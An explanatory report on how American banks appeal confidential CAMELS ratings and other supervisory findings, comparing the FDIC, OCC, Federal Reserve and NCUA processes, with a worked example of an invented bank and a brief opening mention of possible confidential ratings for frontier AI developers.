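# How banks appeal confidential supervisory ratings, and what review rights AI developers should have

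## How a bank comes to hold a rating it disputes

Government examiners periodically inspect the books, risks and management of every American bank with insured deposits. They write a report and grade the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on a scale called CAMELS. The agencies keep the grade secret, but it affects how much the bank pays for deposit insurance, whether it can buy another bank, and how soon the examiners return. Since 1994 federal law has required each agency to hear appeals against its own examiners' findings, but few banks appeal and fewer win. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, would face much the same problem if governments began to give them confidential ratings with real consequences.

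Which agency rates a bank depends on the bank's charter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, supervises national banks and federal savings associations, which hold federal charters. A state-chartered bank is supervised by its state and by a federal agency, which is the Federal Reserve, the central bank, if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) if it has not. The FDIC also insures deposits at all these banks, so it has money at stake in many banks that another agency examines. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) supervises and insures credit unions, which their members own. The four agencies together supervise more than 8,500 institutions, according to *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan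 Lewis.

### One examination, start to finish

Suppose a national bank with $2 billion in assets is due for its examination. The law requires a full on-site examination every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. In September 2026, the agencies raised the size limit for the 18-month cycle to $6 billion in assets, according to an OCC notice carried by Newsroom America. Regulators estimated that as many as 188 more community banks may qualify (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle*).

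Some weeks before an examination, the examiners ask the bank for loan files, board minutes, internal audit reports and forecasts of cash needs. Once on site, they read a sample of the loan files and judge how likely each borrower is to repay. They also check whether the bank's controls work as its written policies describe, and they interview the people who run them. If examiners classify one large loan as doubtful, the bank may have to set aside a bigger allowance for credit losses, which reduces its earnings and, through them, its capital. A bank that disputes the classification of that loan may therefore also dispute its ratings for asset quality, earnings and capital.

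As examiners firm up their conclusions, they present drafts to the bank's management. Findings are easiest to dispute at this stage. A loan officer who can produce a newer appraisal of the collateral, for example, may get a finding dropped before it goes into a report. The OCC prefers disputes to end here, and its *Bank Appeals Process* (2026), a proposal to rewrite its appeal rules, describes informal and amicable resolution as the agency's existing "core policy".

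The examiners then hold an exit meeting, where they present their findings to management and usually indicate the ratings they have in mind. More senior officials still have to review the draft and can change it, so under the OCC's existing rules a bank cannot appeal a preliminary conclusion and must wait for the final report of examination or some other written decision.

The final report goes to the board of directors. It contains the ratings and the reasons for them, and often matters requiring attention, which are written criticisms of problems the agency expects the bank to correct. A bank can resent these as much as a rating, since fixing the problems takes staff and money. OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a joint rule in force since 2 November 2026, revised the framework for these criticisms, including the threshold for issuing one.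 According to another law firm's note, Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026), the Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance.

### What the grades mean and what a bad one costs

The CAMELS system comes from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which the four agencies and some other regulators agree on common standards. The council recommended the system in 1979 and revised it in 1996. In May 2026 it proposed a further revision in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice is also a good short account of how the system has worked.

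Examiners give a bank six component ratings, whose initials spell CAMELS: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether the bank can meet demands for cash) and sensitivity to market risk, which mostly means exposure to changes in interest rates. They then give the bank one composite rating. The composite is usually close to the component ratings but is not their average, and examiners may weigh some components more heavily. A composite of 1 or 2 means the bank is sound. A 3 means the agency has some concern but thinks failure unlikely, a 4 means failure is a distinct possibility, and a 5 means it is highly probable.

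In practice, the most important difference is between a 2 and a 3. The FDIC uses CAMELS ratings to set deposit insurance premiums, so a downgrade tends to raise a bank's premiums. The bank can also lose its "well managed" status, which, as the Federal Register notice explains, lets it expand in certain ways without asking first. Under the statute, a 3 for management alone is enough to lose that status, even if the composite rating stays at 2. Mergers also become harder to get approved. The agency may take enforcement action, and it examines a small bank with a composite 3 every 12 months instead of every 18.

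Some evidence suggests that ratings have effects beyond the bank itself. The FFIEC's notice cites research by Kupiec and colleagues (2017), who found that loans grew substantially more slowly at downgraded banks, after controlling for some other factors. It is hard to know how much of that the rating caused, since a bank in trouble would probably lend less whatever its rating.

### Why the arguments gather around management

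For five of the six components, a dispute at least starts from figures, such as the bank's capital, overdue loans and cash. Examiners still use judgment, and can rate capital a 3 at a bank that exceeds every regulatory minimum if they think its particular risks call for more. But the bank, the examiners and a reviewer can all look at the same figures.

There is no such number for management. Examiners ask whether the directors oversee the business properly, the internal audit is adequate, senior managers get accurate and timely information, and the bank could cope with a change in conditions. Two competent examiners could reach different conclusions from the same board minutes.

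In a typical dispute, a bank with good earnings, clean loans and plenty of capital receives a 3 for management because the examiners find its controls weak. The bank argues that its results prove the managers competent. The examiners reply that the results prove only that nothing has gone wrong so far, and that controls matter most when conditions turn. Both arguments have some merit. A rating that isn't tied to the bank's figures is very hard to rebut, but the FFIEC's notice cites work by Correia and colleagues (2025) suggesting that supervisory ratings have been more informative about bank failure than balance sheet measures alone. If that is right, confining examiners to the numbers would lose some of the information their judgment provides.

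Management is the component that leaves the most room for disagreement, and under the 1996 text examiners are to give it "special consideration" when they set the composite. They appear to have done so. According to the Federal Register notice, the agencies analyzed ratings from 2000 to 2025 and found that management had been the most influential component in determining the composite, particularly in recent years.

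### The 2026 revision moves the argument

The FFIEC's May proposal would delete the "special consideration" sentence. It would also drop several factors examiners now consider when rating management, including the depth of the management team, succession plans, and the bank's responsiveness to earlier recommendations from auditors and supervisors. Most important for future disputes, weak risk management would generally justify a management rating of 3 or worse only where it results in "material financial risk" to the bank. The proposal would keep exceptions for unreliable financial reporting, failure to safeguard assets, and significant noncompliance with the law.

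A rule like that would encourage a bank to argue that problems with its paperwork did not matter instead of denying them. For example, a bank might have a poorly protected payments system but never have lost money through it. Under the 1996 text, examiners need to show that the controls are less than satisfactory. Under the May text, they would also have to connect the weakness to a material financial risk, and the bank would contest that connection.

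The outcome of that contest would be hard to predict because the proposal did not define "material financial risk." Campbell (2026) reported in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* that banks, credit unions and supervisors all warned the FFIEC that the ambiguity would cause trouble later. Those parties rarely share a complaint about ratings, which makes this one more persuasive. Banks also wanted the council to go further by setting sharper limits on downgrades and possibly ending management ratings, according to Law360's *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'*.

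The 1996 system lets examiners consider factors beyond the listed ones. In a smaller change that could also affect appeals, the May proposal would allow this only in exceptional circumstances or where business practices have evolved, and examiners would be expected to document and explain any extra factor. A bank could then object that examiners had used an unlisted factor without giving a reason, which is much easier to prove than that its directors are effective.

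On 4 December 2026 the FFIEC (2026) announced final revisions to CAMELS. The council kept the system's basic structure, tied the ratings more closely to factors that materially affect a bank's financial condition and risk profile, and recommended that its member agencies adopt the result. The announcement describes the final system's aims but not its definitions, so it is not evidence that the May wording survived intact.

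The recommendation does not affect an agency's ratings until that agency adopts it. The OCC expects to issue its own proposal shortly, and its examiners will keep using the system it adopted earlier until that process is complete, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026). If a national bank receives a 3 for management this winter and disputes it, the 1996 text will therefore apply.

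### A secret grade and a right to appeal it

The bank's directors and senior managers learn its ratings, but ratings, examination reports and related material are confidential supervisory information, which belongs to the agency even when the bank holds a copy. The bank may share this information within a small circle that includes its own staff and, on conditions, its outside lawyers and auditors. It needs the agency's permission to share it with anyone else. A bank that dislikes its CAMELS rating therefore can't publish a rebuttal and let investors decide, as a company can with its credit rating, so it depends more on whatever hearing the agency provides.

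Until 1994, the banking agencies had no general duty to provide a process for appealing examiners' decisions. The OCC created its first in June 1993, under Comptroller Eugene Ludwig, in Banking Circular 272. Congress used it as the model for a general requirement the following year, and the OCC says it needed only minor changes to comply. The OCC has amended the process three times since it adopted final guidance in 1996, without significantly changing its structure.

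The general requirement for an appeals process comes from section 309 of the Riegle Community Development and Regulatory Improvement Act of 1994, now in the U.S. Code as *Regulatory appeals process, ombudsman, and alternative dispute resolution* (2021). Congress gave the OCC, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the NCUA 180 days, until March 1995, to set up an "independent intra-agency appellate process" for material supervisory determinations. These are examiners' findings important enough to appeal, such as a rating, the classification of a significant loan or a matter requiring attention. Formal enforcement actions, such as cease-and-desist orders, follow a separate process.

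The statute requires each agency to hear and decide appeals "expeditiously" and to have appropriate safeguards to protect the bank from retaliation by examiners. The safeguards requirement shows that Congress saw how awkward the bank's position is, since it is complaining about people who will be back within 18 months to grade it again. Each agency must also appoint an ombudsman, who acts as a go-between for anyone with a problem arising from the agency's regulatory work and must make sure that people can come forward in confidence.

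Section 309 defines an "independent" reviewer as someone inside the agency who "does not directly or indirectly report" to the person whose decision the bank disputes. This is far narrower than the ordinary meaning of the word, which most readers would probably take to require a judge or at least someone from outside the agency. The definition bars subordinates from reviewing their boss's decisions, but it allows a boss to review a subordinate's decision, or a colleague from another department to do so.

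Congress also did not specify how much weight the reviewer should give the examiners' opinion, or whether the disputed rating takes effect during the appeal. It left those choices to the agencies whose decisions were under review.

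## What a bank may appeal, and what happens while it waits

Section 309 requires every agency to hear appeals about at least three subjects, which are examination ratings, the adequacy of a bank's reserves for loan losses, and the classification of loans that are significant to the bank. Congress excluded from this process the appointment of a conservator or receiver, the official who takes over a failing bank to run it or wind it up. It also excluded prompt corrective action, the restrictions that regulators impose as a bank's capital falls below set levels.

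At the FDIC, a bank can still appeal the findings that led to prompt corrective action, such as the loan classifications that used up its capital, but the decision may come too late to help. The OCC's February 2026 proposal would require a decision within 30 days when a finding leaves a bank critically undercapitalized, the last stage before receivership. If the law required a receiver sooner, the OCC would appoint one and the appeal would become moot.

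### The agencies' own lists

The FDIC's current list comes from guidelines it published in the Federal Register (2026) in January. They took effect on 4 August, when the FDIC announced the launch of its new Office of Supervisory Appeals. The guidelines name 17 kinds of finding that a bank can appeal. These include CAMELS ratings, matters requiring attention, and separate ratings for information technology, trust business, consumer compliance and community lending. A bank can also appeal a decision to place it under an informal enforcement action, such as a memorandum of understanding, or a finding that it has not complied with one. A catch-all also covers any other finding that may affect the bank's capital, earnings, operating flexibility or level of supervision.

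The OCC's 2013 guidance, by contrast, allows a bank to appeal any supervisory decision outside a list of exceptions. The February proposal, which would replace that guidance, would keep this approach and most of the exceptions. It would also open the process to institutions that section 309 does not cover, including uninsured trust banks and payment stablecoin issuers that the OCC regulates.

The law firm Davis Polk (2026) set the two agencies' rules side by side and concluded that the matters a bank cannot appeal are, in practice, quite similar. That seems right for receiverships and prompt corrective action, but some of the remaining differences could decide whether a bank gets a hearing at all:

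- **Loans.** The OCC allows an appeal over any individual loan rating. The FDIC requires the disputed loans to exceed 10 percent of the bank's total capital, singly or together.
- **Violations of law.** A national bank can appeal any finding that it broke the law. At the FDIC the violation must be one that may affect the bank's finances, its operating flexibility or how closely the agency supervises it.
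- **Discrimination in lending.** When OCC examiners find reason to believe that a bank has discriminated, the agency refers the matter to the Justice Department or notifies the housing department, and the bank has 15 days to appeal. The FDIC treats its own referrals as formal enforcement decisions, so a bank cannot appeal them.
- **Licensing.** The OCC hears appeals about licensing decisions. The FDIC hears appeals about some denied applications, but only after it has granted a request to reconsider them.

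Neither agency will hear an argument that its policy is wrong. A bank may argue that examiners applied a policy inconsistently, but the FDIC refers requests to change a policy to the Chairperson's office. The FDIC also declined a request to allow appeals about the procedural fairness of an examination, pointing to its ombudsman and an informal review by the head of the relevant division.

Banks can still appeal matters requiring attention, but the standard for issuing them has changed. Under the OCC and FDIC's joint rule, published in September in the Federal Register (2026), examiners can issue one for an imprudent practice only if it has caused material financial harm or they reasonably expect it to under foreseeable conditions. They can also issue one for an actual violation of banking law. This gives banks a written standard to cite in an appeal. Examiners can still raise lesser weaknesses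 as "supervisory observations", which banks could not appeal under the OCC's proposal. That would be a fair trade if observations remain suggestions, as the joint rule intends. If examiners treated one as an order, the bank would have to complain to the ombudsman.

### The facts behind an enforcement action

The limits on what a bank may appeal are hardest to draw around formal enforcement. A bank contests a formal order separately, before an administrative law judge, and neither agency allows a supervisory appeal of the order itself. But the facts that lead an agency to seek an order often also lead examiners to downgrade the bank. If the agency bars appeals over those facts, the bank can appeal its rating but cannot dispute the main reason for it.

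Suppose that, under the FDIC's older guidelines, examiners decided a bank's lending controls were poor, downgraded it, and began preparing an order. The bank could appeal the downgrade on the normal schedule, but it couldn't include the facts behind the proposed order in the record. It would have to wait for a decision on the enforcement action before appealing some of the findings. In the meantime, the FDIC would offer it a consent order, a negotiated order that the bank accepts without a hearing. If the bank signed, no judge would examine the facts either. The FDIC acknowledged this problem when it proposed the new guidelines in July 2025, noting that many of its enforcement actions end in such agreements.

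The bank could refuse to sign the order and have a hearing, but the hearing would decide whether the order was justified, not whether the bank deserves a rating of 2 or 3. One commenter also told the FDIC that administrative law judges defer to examiners' conclusions, so a hearing is a poor substitute for an appeal.

The 2026 guidelines let the bank dispute the underlying facts in some of these cases. If the FDIC proposes a formal action, the bank can contest those facts as part of an appeal against its rating or another finding, unless the action rests on one of two grounds:

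1. unsafe or unsound practices; or
2. violations of the rules on money laundering, terrorist financing or sanctions.

If an action rests even partly on either ground, the bank cannot contest any of its underlying facts in the appeal. The FDIC reasons that these cases are more likely to be urgent, and that a test based on the legal ground for the action is easier to apply than a case-by-case judgment.

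The test is clear, but it excludes many appeals. CAMELS rates safety and soundness, so a bank with a serious downgrade is quite likely to face an action for unsafe or unsound practices. The joint rule narrows that term by requiring that a practice depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and that it have caused material harm to the bank's financial condition, be likely to cause such harm, or be likely to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The agencies declined to put numbers on "likely" or "material" and left both to examiners' judgment. The FDIC can therefore block an appeal by how it characterizes the facts, and the bank cannot dispute that characterization through a supervisory appeal.

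The FDIC must give the bank written notice of the ground for its action, and the notice does not affect an appeal the bank has already filed. A bank that expects an enforcement action therefore has good reason to file early instead of using its full 60 days. After the notice, the FDIC has 120 days to open a formal investigation, bring charges or send the bank a draft consent order. The 120 days restart if the bank submits more information. If the bank rejects the draft in writing, the FDIC has another 90 days to investigate or bring charges. If the FDIC misses a deadline, the bank gets its appeal rights back.

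However, the Chairperson can extend both deadlines once the agency has told the bank that it is seeking formal authority to act. Two commenters wanted extensions to require the bank's consent, but the FDIC did not agree. The guidelines also do not restore a bank's appeal rights when it signs the consent order. The old problem appears to remain for actions based on unsafe practices or financial crime.

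### Tolling and the expedited schedule

When a bank can appeal the facts behind an enforcement action, the FDIC generally expects to delay the action until the appeal is over. Because the law limits how long the agency can wait before bringing a case, it can ask the bank to sign a tolling agreement, which suspends that time limit. If the bank refuses, it loses the right to dispute those facts. This seems a reasonable exchange, because a bank could otherwise use an appeal to run out the time limit, and a bank that signs gives up only a defense based on delay that its own appeal would help to cause.

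The Office of Supervisory Appeals also puts such cases on an expedited schedule, though the guidelines don't specify a number of days. The FDIC may still pursue the enforcement action at the same time in some circumstances, and gives the example of a downgrade in which the facts behind the action played only a small part.

Commenters had asked for more. One wanted banks to have four weeks to appeal after each notice, with enforcement paused until the decision. Another suggested letting banks file a special petition directly with the Office in urgent cases.

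### The OCC's cut-off

The OCC's proposal would let a national bank appeal any conclusion in its final examination report, including facts that might later support a formal action of any kind. Once the OCC told the bank that it had approved an action arising from a finding, the bank could appeal that finding only by arguing that examiners had failed to follow the agency's policies and standards. Davis Polk considers even this limited right to appeal important, because banks facing enforcement are often the most likely to appeal. The 2013 guidance similarly restricts appeals of findings tied to enforcement actions.

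The OCC's proposal is more generous than the FDIC's approach in the early weeks, because a bank accused of unsafe practices can contest the facts. But the OCC controls when that period ends. Its proposal doesn't include equivalents of the FDIC's 120-day and 90-day limits or say that enforcement is expected to wait for the appeal. A bank would do well to file as soon as it has the report.

### What binds the bank in the meantime

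Filing an appeal does not normally suspend the finding, so the bank must start correcting the problem and keep the lower rating while it waits. At the FDIC, the division that made the finding has 45 days to reconsider it. The bank then has 30 days to appeal to the Office, whose panel must meet within 90 days and decide within another 45. If everyone uses the full time, the process takes 210 days. The OCC's proposed limits add up to 105 days for a bank that tries the Deputy Comptroller first, or 45 if it goes straight to the new Appeals Board, although the OCC could extend them.

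A bank that cannot wait for the outcome of its appeal may ask for a stay. At the FDIC, the request goes to the Division Director, who heads the division whose examiners made the finding. The Director generally decides within 21 days and gives written reasons, and should weigh the potential harms in them. According to the FDIC's Federal Register notice, a stay might leave a serious risk unaddressed, while refusing one might force a bank to restate its published accounts and alarm the market over a finding that is later overturned. The Director can also grant a stay with conditions or a time limit.

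The Director decides whether to suspend a finding during an appeal to the Office of Supervisory Appeals, even though the Director will usually have already reviewed the finding and sided with the examiners. A commenter asked the FDIC to give that power to the Office. The agency accepted that the change would enhance independence, but kept the power with the Director because it considered suspending a finding a matter of supervisory judgment. That is a weak reason, since the Office exists to make supervisory judgments of its own.

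The OCC currently grants stays only in "appropriate circumstances" and with the Comptroller's prior consent. Under its proposal, the Deputy Comptroller or the Appeals Board would grant a bank's request if three conditions held:

1. delay would not create a risk of immediate financial harm to an institution that the OCC supervises;
2. the finding would impose costs on the bank before the agency could decide the appeal; and
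3. delay would not harm the public interest.

The OCC would ask for less evidence of burden from community banks, and it would presume that most stays should go to institutions with limited resources. Davis Polk considers this test clearer than the FDIC's but possibly harder to meet. Neither agency's test includes the bank's chance of winning, which courts normally consider before suspending a decision.

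### Should stays be automatic?

The best argument for automatic stays is that if examiners require a new compliance system and the bank builds it during the appeal, the bank cannot recover the cost by winning. The OCC concedes that this can discourage appeals. An automatic stay would also spare banks the awkwardness of asking the official who lost the argument, or who made the original decision, to suspend that decision.

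However, some findings concern dangers too urgent to leave for 210 days, or even 45. A bank short of cash could fail while its appeal was pending, leaving the deposit insurance fund with the loss. An automatic stay would also give banks a reason to appeal findings they knew to be correct, just to postpone the cost of complying.

The OCC's own estimates suggest that this last worry is smaller than it sounds. The agency assumes that a typical finding costs $1 million to fix and that a stay postpones the spending by 90 days. At an interest rate of 7 percent a year, the saving to a bank that eventually loses is

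$1,000,000 − $1,000,000 / (1 + 0.07 × 90/360) ≈ $17,200.

The OCC also assumes that an appeal costs the bank $100,000. On those figures, the savings from delay alone would cover the cost of an appeal only if the finding cost about $5.8 million or more to fix. Some findings do cost several million dollars to fix, and a stay could be worth far more to a bank that needed to keep its rating of 2 long enough to complete a merger. For ordinary findings, though, a stay would mainly benefit banks that win their appeals.

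An automatic stay therefore makes most sense for findings that require expensive changes to systems or paperwork, where a few months' delay does little damage, and least sense for findings about capital or liquidity. The OCC's first condition would sort many cases roughly this way, but someone at the agency would still have to apply it.

### An invented bank with a consent order on the way

Larkmoor Bank has $2 billion in assets and $200 million in total capital. In a new examination report, examiners lowered its composite and management ratings from 2 to 3 and classified two loans, of $15 million and $9 million, as doubtful. They also found that Larkmoor misstated borrowing costs to several hundred customers, in violation of the Truth in Lending Act, and issued a matter requiring attention directing the bank to replace the software responsible. Agency lawyers are drafting a consent order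 about the disclosures.

If Larkmoor is a state bank supervised by the FDIC, its options depend on the legal ground for the order. The order might rest only on the lending violations, or the FDIC's notice might also cite the bank's lack of an emergency funding plan as an unsafe practice. If Larkmoor is a national bank under the OCC's proposal, its options depend on whether the agency has told it that the order is approved.

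| Finding | FDIC: lending law only | FDIC: unsafe practice also cited | OCC: before approval | OCC: after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite and management ratings | Yes | Yes, but without the facts behind the order | Yes | Unclear |
| Both loans ($24 million) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The $15 million loan alone | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosure violations and the software demand | Yes, with a tolling agreement if the FDIC asks for one | No, unless Larkmoor filed before the notice | Yes | Only on whether examiners followed policy |
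| The consent order | No | No | No | No |

Together the loans equal 12 percent of Larkmoor's capital, which meets the FDIC's threshold, but the larger loan alone is only 7.5 percent, which doesn't. The last column lists the ratings as unclear because the OCC's draft restricts appeals against a finding from which the enforcement action arises. A management rating that rests only partly on the disclosure failures might or might not fit that description.

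Now suppose that the new software costs $1 million and Larkmoor asks for a stay. The bank would have to spend the money before its appeal was decided, and delaying the software would not threaten its finances, so the request would probably meet the OCC's first two conditions. The third would be harder to meet, because customers would keep receiving wrong figures. An FDIC Division Director would also have to weigh that harm, and might grant the stay on the condition that the bank's staff check every disclosure by hand.

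Larkmoor has also applied to the FDIC to buy a smaller bank. Because the disputed rating could affect approval, the FDIC will set the application aside until the appeal is over, unless Larkmoor asks it to go ahead. Larkmoor must either delay the purchase, perhaps by seven months, or have the FDIC judge the application while Larkmoor is still rated 3.

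## Who hears appeals at the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the NCUA

Section 309 lets an agency's own officials hear appeals as long as they don't report to whoever made the disputed finding. Within that limit, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the NCUA have set up quite different systems.

One way to compare these appeals processes is by whether someone with authority over supervision can influence the result. An official who runs examinations will often want the examiners' findings to stand, if only to keep up their morale, and may sometimes want one reversed. If that official picks the reviewers or controls their careers, a bank can't be sure the reviewers decided its case on the merits, even if they did.

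| System | Where the bank files | First decision | Final decision | Who picks or oversees the final reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCC, 2013 guidance | Deputy Comptroller or Ombudsman | Deputy Comptroller (optional) | Ombudsman | The Comptroller |
| OCC, 2026 proposal | Deputy Comptroller or Appeals Board | Deputy Comptroller (optional) | Appeals Board | The Comptroller |
| Federal Reserve | The Board's Ombudsman | Three staff, mostly or all from other Reserve Banks | Three people, at least two of them Board staff | A division director at the Board |
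| NCUA | The office that made the finding | That office, then a committee of three senior staff | The NCUA's board | The President, with the Senate's consent |

### The OCC's Ombudsman

A national bank can appeal to either the Deputy Comptroller in charge of the division that made the decision or the Ombudsman, who works outside the examiners' chain of command and reports directly to the Comptroller, who heads the OCC. The bank has 60 days to appeal after it receives the written decision. Its president or chief executive submits the appeal with the board's approval and names the supervisory standards that the bank thinks examiners misapplied. The OCC will waive the 60-day limit while a bank is trying in good faith to settle the dispute informally.

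Suppose Larkmoor is a national bank and wants its management rating put back to 2. If it appeals to the Deputy Comptroller, the Deputy Comptroller calls the bank to discuss the process and has seven days to say whether the OCC accepts the appeal. The Deputy Comptroller then gets a written response from the managers involved in the dispute and should decide within 45 days. If Larkmoor loses, it has 15 days to appeal to the Ombudsman, who follows much the same steps and also has 45 days. Larkmoor could save up to 60 days by going straight to the Ombudsman, but it would then have one chance to appeal instead of two.

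At the first stage of an OCC appeal, a Deputy Comptroller reviews the work of their own division, so the process is closer to a request for reconsideration than to an independent review. A Deputy Comptroller who took part in the decision, even indirectly, must pass the appeal to the Ombudsman. This stage may correct obvious mistakes quickly, but the OCC itself has asked whether it offers banks meaningful redress.

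Appeals over large loans shared by several banks have a separate first stage, because the agencies review those loans jointly. A bank has 14 days to appeal the grade. A panel of senior credit examiners from several agencies, none of whom voted on the original grade, then recommends a decision. The whole stage normally takes 30 days, and a bank that loses can appeal to the Ombudsman. In these cases people from outside the OCC already help review its findings, although all of them are examiners.

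The OCC's *Bank Appeals* page describes the agency's process as "an independent avenue" for resolving disputes. The process is independent in that the Ombudsman does not answer to any examiner or Deputy Comptroller. But everyone at the OCC who could hear an appeal, including the Ombudsman, ultimately answers to the Comptroller, who is also responsible for supervision. Comptroller Jonathan Gould (2026), in *One Year Accomplishments*, a speech to agency staff, listed this "single principal structure" among the OCC's strengths because it allows the agency to act quickly.

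That doesn't show that Comptrollers interfere. An Ombudsman with the Comptroller's support may be more willing to overrule a Deputy Comptroller than an official without it. But the bank can't tell whether the Ombudsman has that support.

### The proposed Appeals Board

In February 2026 the OCC proposed to move the final decision from the Ombudsman to a three-member Appeals Board. One member would be the chief national bank examiner, a senior OCC official. The Comptroller would appoint the other two for nonrenewable one-year terms. They could not be current OCC employees and would need relevant experience at a regulator, bank, law firm, consulting firm, trade group or similar organization.

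The Deputy Comptroller stage would remain optional. OCC staff who had no part in the disputed finding would help the new board, which could also gather facts and consult other experts. An OCC lawyer would check every decision against the law and the agency's policy. If an appeal raised a legal question the agency had never settled, the Chief Counsel's Office would decide it instead of the board. The OCC would publish the board's decisions, and any dissents, with the bank's identity removed.

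The Ombudsman would become a neutral liaison who helps banks through the appeals process, asks them after each examination whether they have concerns, and looks into complaints about OCC staff. The OCC reasons that banks will speak more openly to an Ombudsman who won't decide their appeals. This seems right, because a bank that wants confidential advice about whether to appeal currently has to ask the official who may later decide the case.

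The board's two outsiders could outvote the chief national bank examiner, so the proposal would make it harder for anyone inside the agency to control a decision. But the Comptroller would still have a good deal of influence. The Comptroller would choose both outsiders, the board would report to the Comptroller, and if one member had to step aside and the other two disagreed, the Comptroller would decide the appeal.

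The Comptroller's power to decide cases when the panel is split could matter more than it first appears to. According to Gould, the OCC revived the chief examiner's office to make its examination teams more consistent with one another, so the chief examiner may well have advised on a difficult finding before the bank appealed it, and would then have to step aside. The two outsiders would hear the case alone, and if they disagreed, it would go to the Comptroller.

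The chief national bank examiner is responsible for making examination teams consistent, and so is well placed to notice when one team has been unusually harsh. But if a bank complains about an approach that all the teams share, the chief examiner may have encouraged that approach, which is a problem even if the chief examiner has had no contact with the case.

The proposal would also loosen the rule on when a Deputy Comptroller must give up an appeal. The current rule covers anyone who took part in the decision, directly or indirectly. The new one would cover only those who were "substantively involved", meaning they directly approved, advised on or recommended the decision or a finding behind it. A Deputy Comptroller who sat through briefings on Larkmoor without giving an opinion would probably have to give up the appeal under the current rule, but might not under the proposal.

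### One-year terms and the other options

The OCC chose non-renewable terms to remove the pressure on appointees to side with the agency in the hope of reappointment, and they do remove it. But the terms are so short that a Comptroller could replace both outsiders every year and keep choosing people whose views matched the agency's current policy. Longer, staggered terms would leave some members in place when a new Comptroller arrived.

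The influence could also favor banks. A Comptroller who thought examiners were too strict could appoint two people who agreed, and the board might then reverse correct findings. The deposit insurance fund would bear part of the cost.

One year also leaves little time to learn the job. The OCC budgets $365,400 a year in salary and benefits for each appointee, but a good candidate would have to leave other work for a post that ends after twelve months. The agency asked whether a one-year term would make it hard to hire experts and whether the turnover would delay cases. It suggested two, three or four years as alternatives.

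It also asked for comment on several other ways to choose the decision-makers:

- three outside appointees and no OCC officials;
- one outside appointee and two OCC officials;
- a board that includes the Ombudsman or the Chief Counsel;
- OCC employees from parts of the agency that had nothing to do with the finding;
- the existing system, with the Ombudsman deciding alone.

The first option would do the most to keep supervisors out of the decision. The second would give OCC officials a majority, which would undo much of the benefit of bringing in an outsider. Adding the Chief Counsel would put a lawyer on the board, but the Chief Counsel's office may already have advised the agency on the same dispute.

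Another idea was to make the appointees part-time and let them hold other jobs. This could attract people who wouldn't leave a career for one year, but the OCC asked whether a bank would be comfortable with a competitor's employee hearing its appeal. The public would have similar reason to worry about a consultant who advises banks on their examinations. The agency also asked whether to prevent former OCC employees from filling the whole board, and whether to require a member with community banking experience.

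The American Bankers Association, the industry's main trade group, strongly supported the proposal but wanted the board to be more independent. According to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA supports proposed reforms to OCC appeals process* (2026), the association recommended creating a pool of independent term appointees and selecting three for each panel. It also asked for due-process protocols for cases where the Comptroller overturns a board decision. This is probably its most important request, because who sits on the board matters much less if the Comptroller can overturn the board's decisions.

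The comment period for the February proposal closed on 20 April 2026. As of 2 December, the OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) list the proposal but no final rule on appeals, so a national bank that appeals this winter will still go to a Deputy Comptroller or the Ombudsman.

### The Federal Reserve's two panels

Most of the Federal Reserve's examiners work for its 12 regional Reserve Banks, under the oversight of the Board of Governors in Washington. The Federal Reserve can therefore ask examiners from one Reserve Bank to review the work of another, an option the OCC lacks.

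The Federal Reserve's first appeals process, adopted in 1995, made only limited use of this. The Reserve Bank that had made the finding selected the first panel, though not from its own employees. A bank that lost could then appeal to the president of that Reserve Bank, and finally to a member of the Board. The *Internal Appeals Process for Material Supervisory Determinations* (2020) cut the three levels to two and removed the local Reserve Bank from both.

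A bank appealing to the Federal Reserve now files with the Board's Ombudsman within 30 days, half the time the OCC allows. Senior managers can decide to appeal as long as they consult the bank's directors. The Board's Ombudsman forwards the appeal and may observe meetings and deliberations if either side asks but, unlike the OCC's Ombudsman, has no say in the result.

Within ten days, the director of the Board division responsible for the subject appoints a panel of three Reserve Bank employees with relevant experience. One may instead come from the Board's staff if the case needs special expertise. None of them may work for the Reserve Bank that made the finding, have given advice on how to resolve the issue, or report to anyone who made the decision. If the bank asked for a meeting when it filed, the panel must hold one, and should do so within 21 days of receiving the appeal. The bank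 can bring a lawyer and argue its case in person, but neither side can cross-examine anyone. The panel has 45 days from receiving the appeal to decide, or up to 75 if it needs more facts.

If the bank loses, it has 14 days to ask for a final review. The same division director appoints a second panel of three, with at least two members from the Board's staff, one of them an associate director or higher. Nobody from the first panel may serve on the second. The second panel has 21 days, with a possible extension of 30, and considers only whether the first decision was reasonable, so in practice the bank's best chance is before the first panel.

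Without extensions, the process takes up to 80 days from filing, compared with 105 for a national bank that uses both stages. When a finding leaves a bank critically undercapitalized, the limit drops to 52 days, which fits within the 90 days the law gives regulators to appoint a receiver or take other action.

These rules are effective at keeping the local examiners and their managers out of the decision, but they do much less to limit the influence of the Board's head of supervision. This official, the division director, picks both panels and, according to the Federal Reserve, has the final say over which examiners work on which bank. The policy doesn't require a director who took part in the disputed rating to let someone else choose the panel. This is a serious gap for the largest banks, because Board staff work closely with the Reserve Banks on those banks' ratings.

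The director must choose panelists who have had no part in the case, and the other 11 Reserve Banks have many qualified people. But a director who knows the candidates could still pick people with a reputation for being strict or lenient without breaking any rule.

The 2020 policy appears to remain in force, and the OCC's proposal cited it in February 2026 as the Federal Reserve's standard. In October the Federal Reserve announced that it would regroup bank supervision into five regions, each under one leader (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). This could weaken one of the policy's protections, because a panelist from one Reserve Bank would no longer be much of an outsider to another if supervisors at both answered to the same regional leader.

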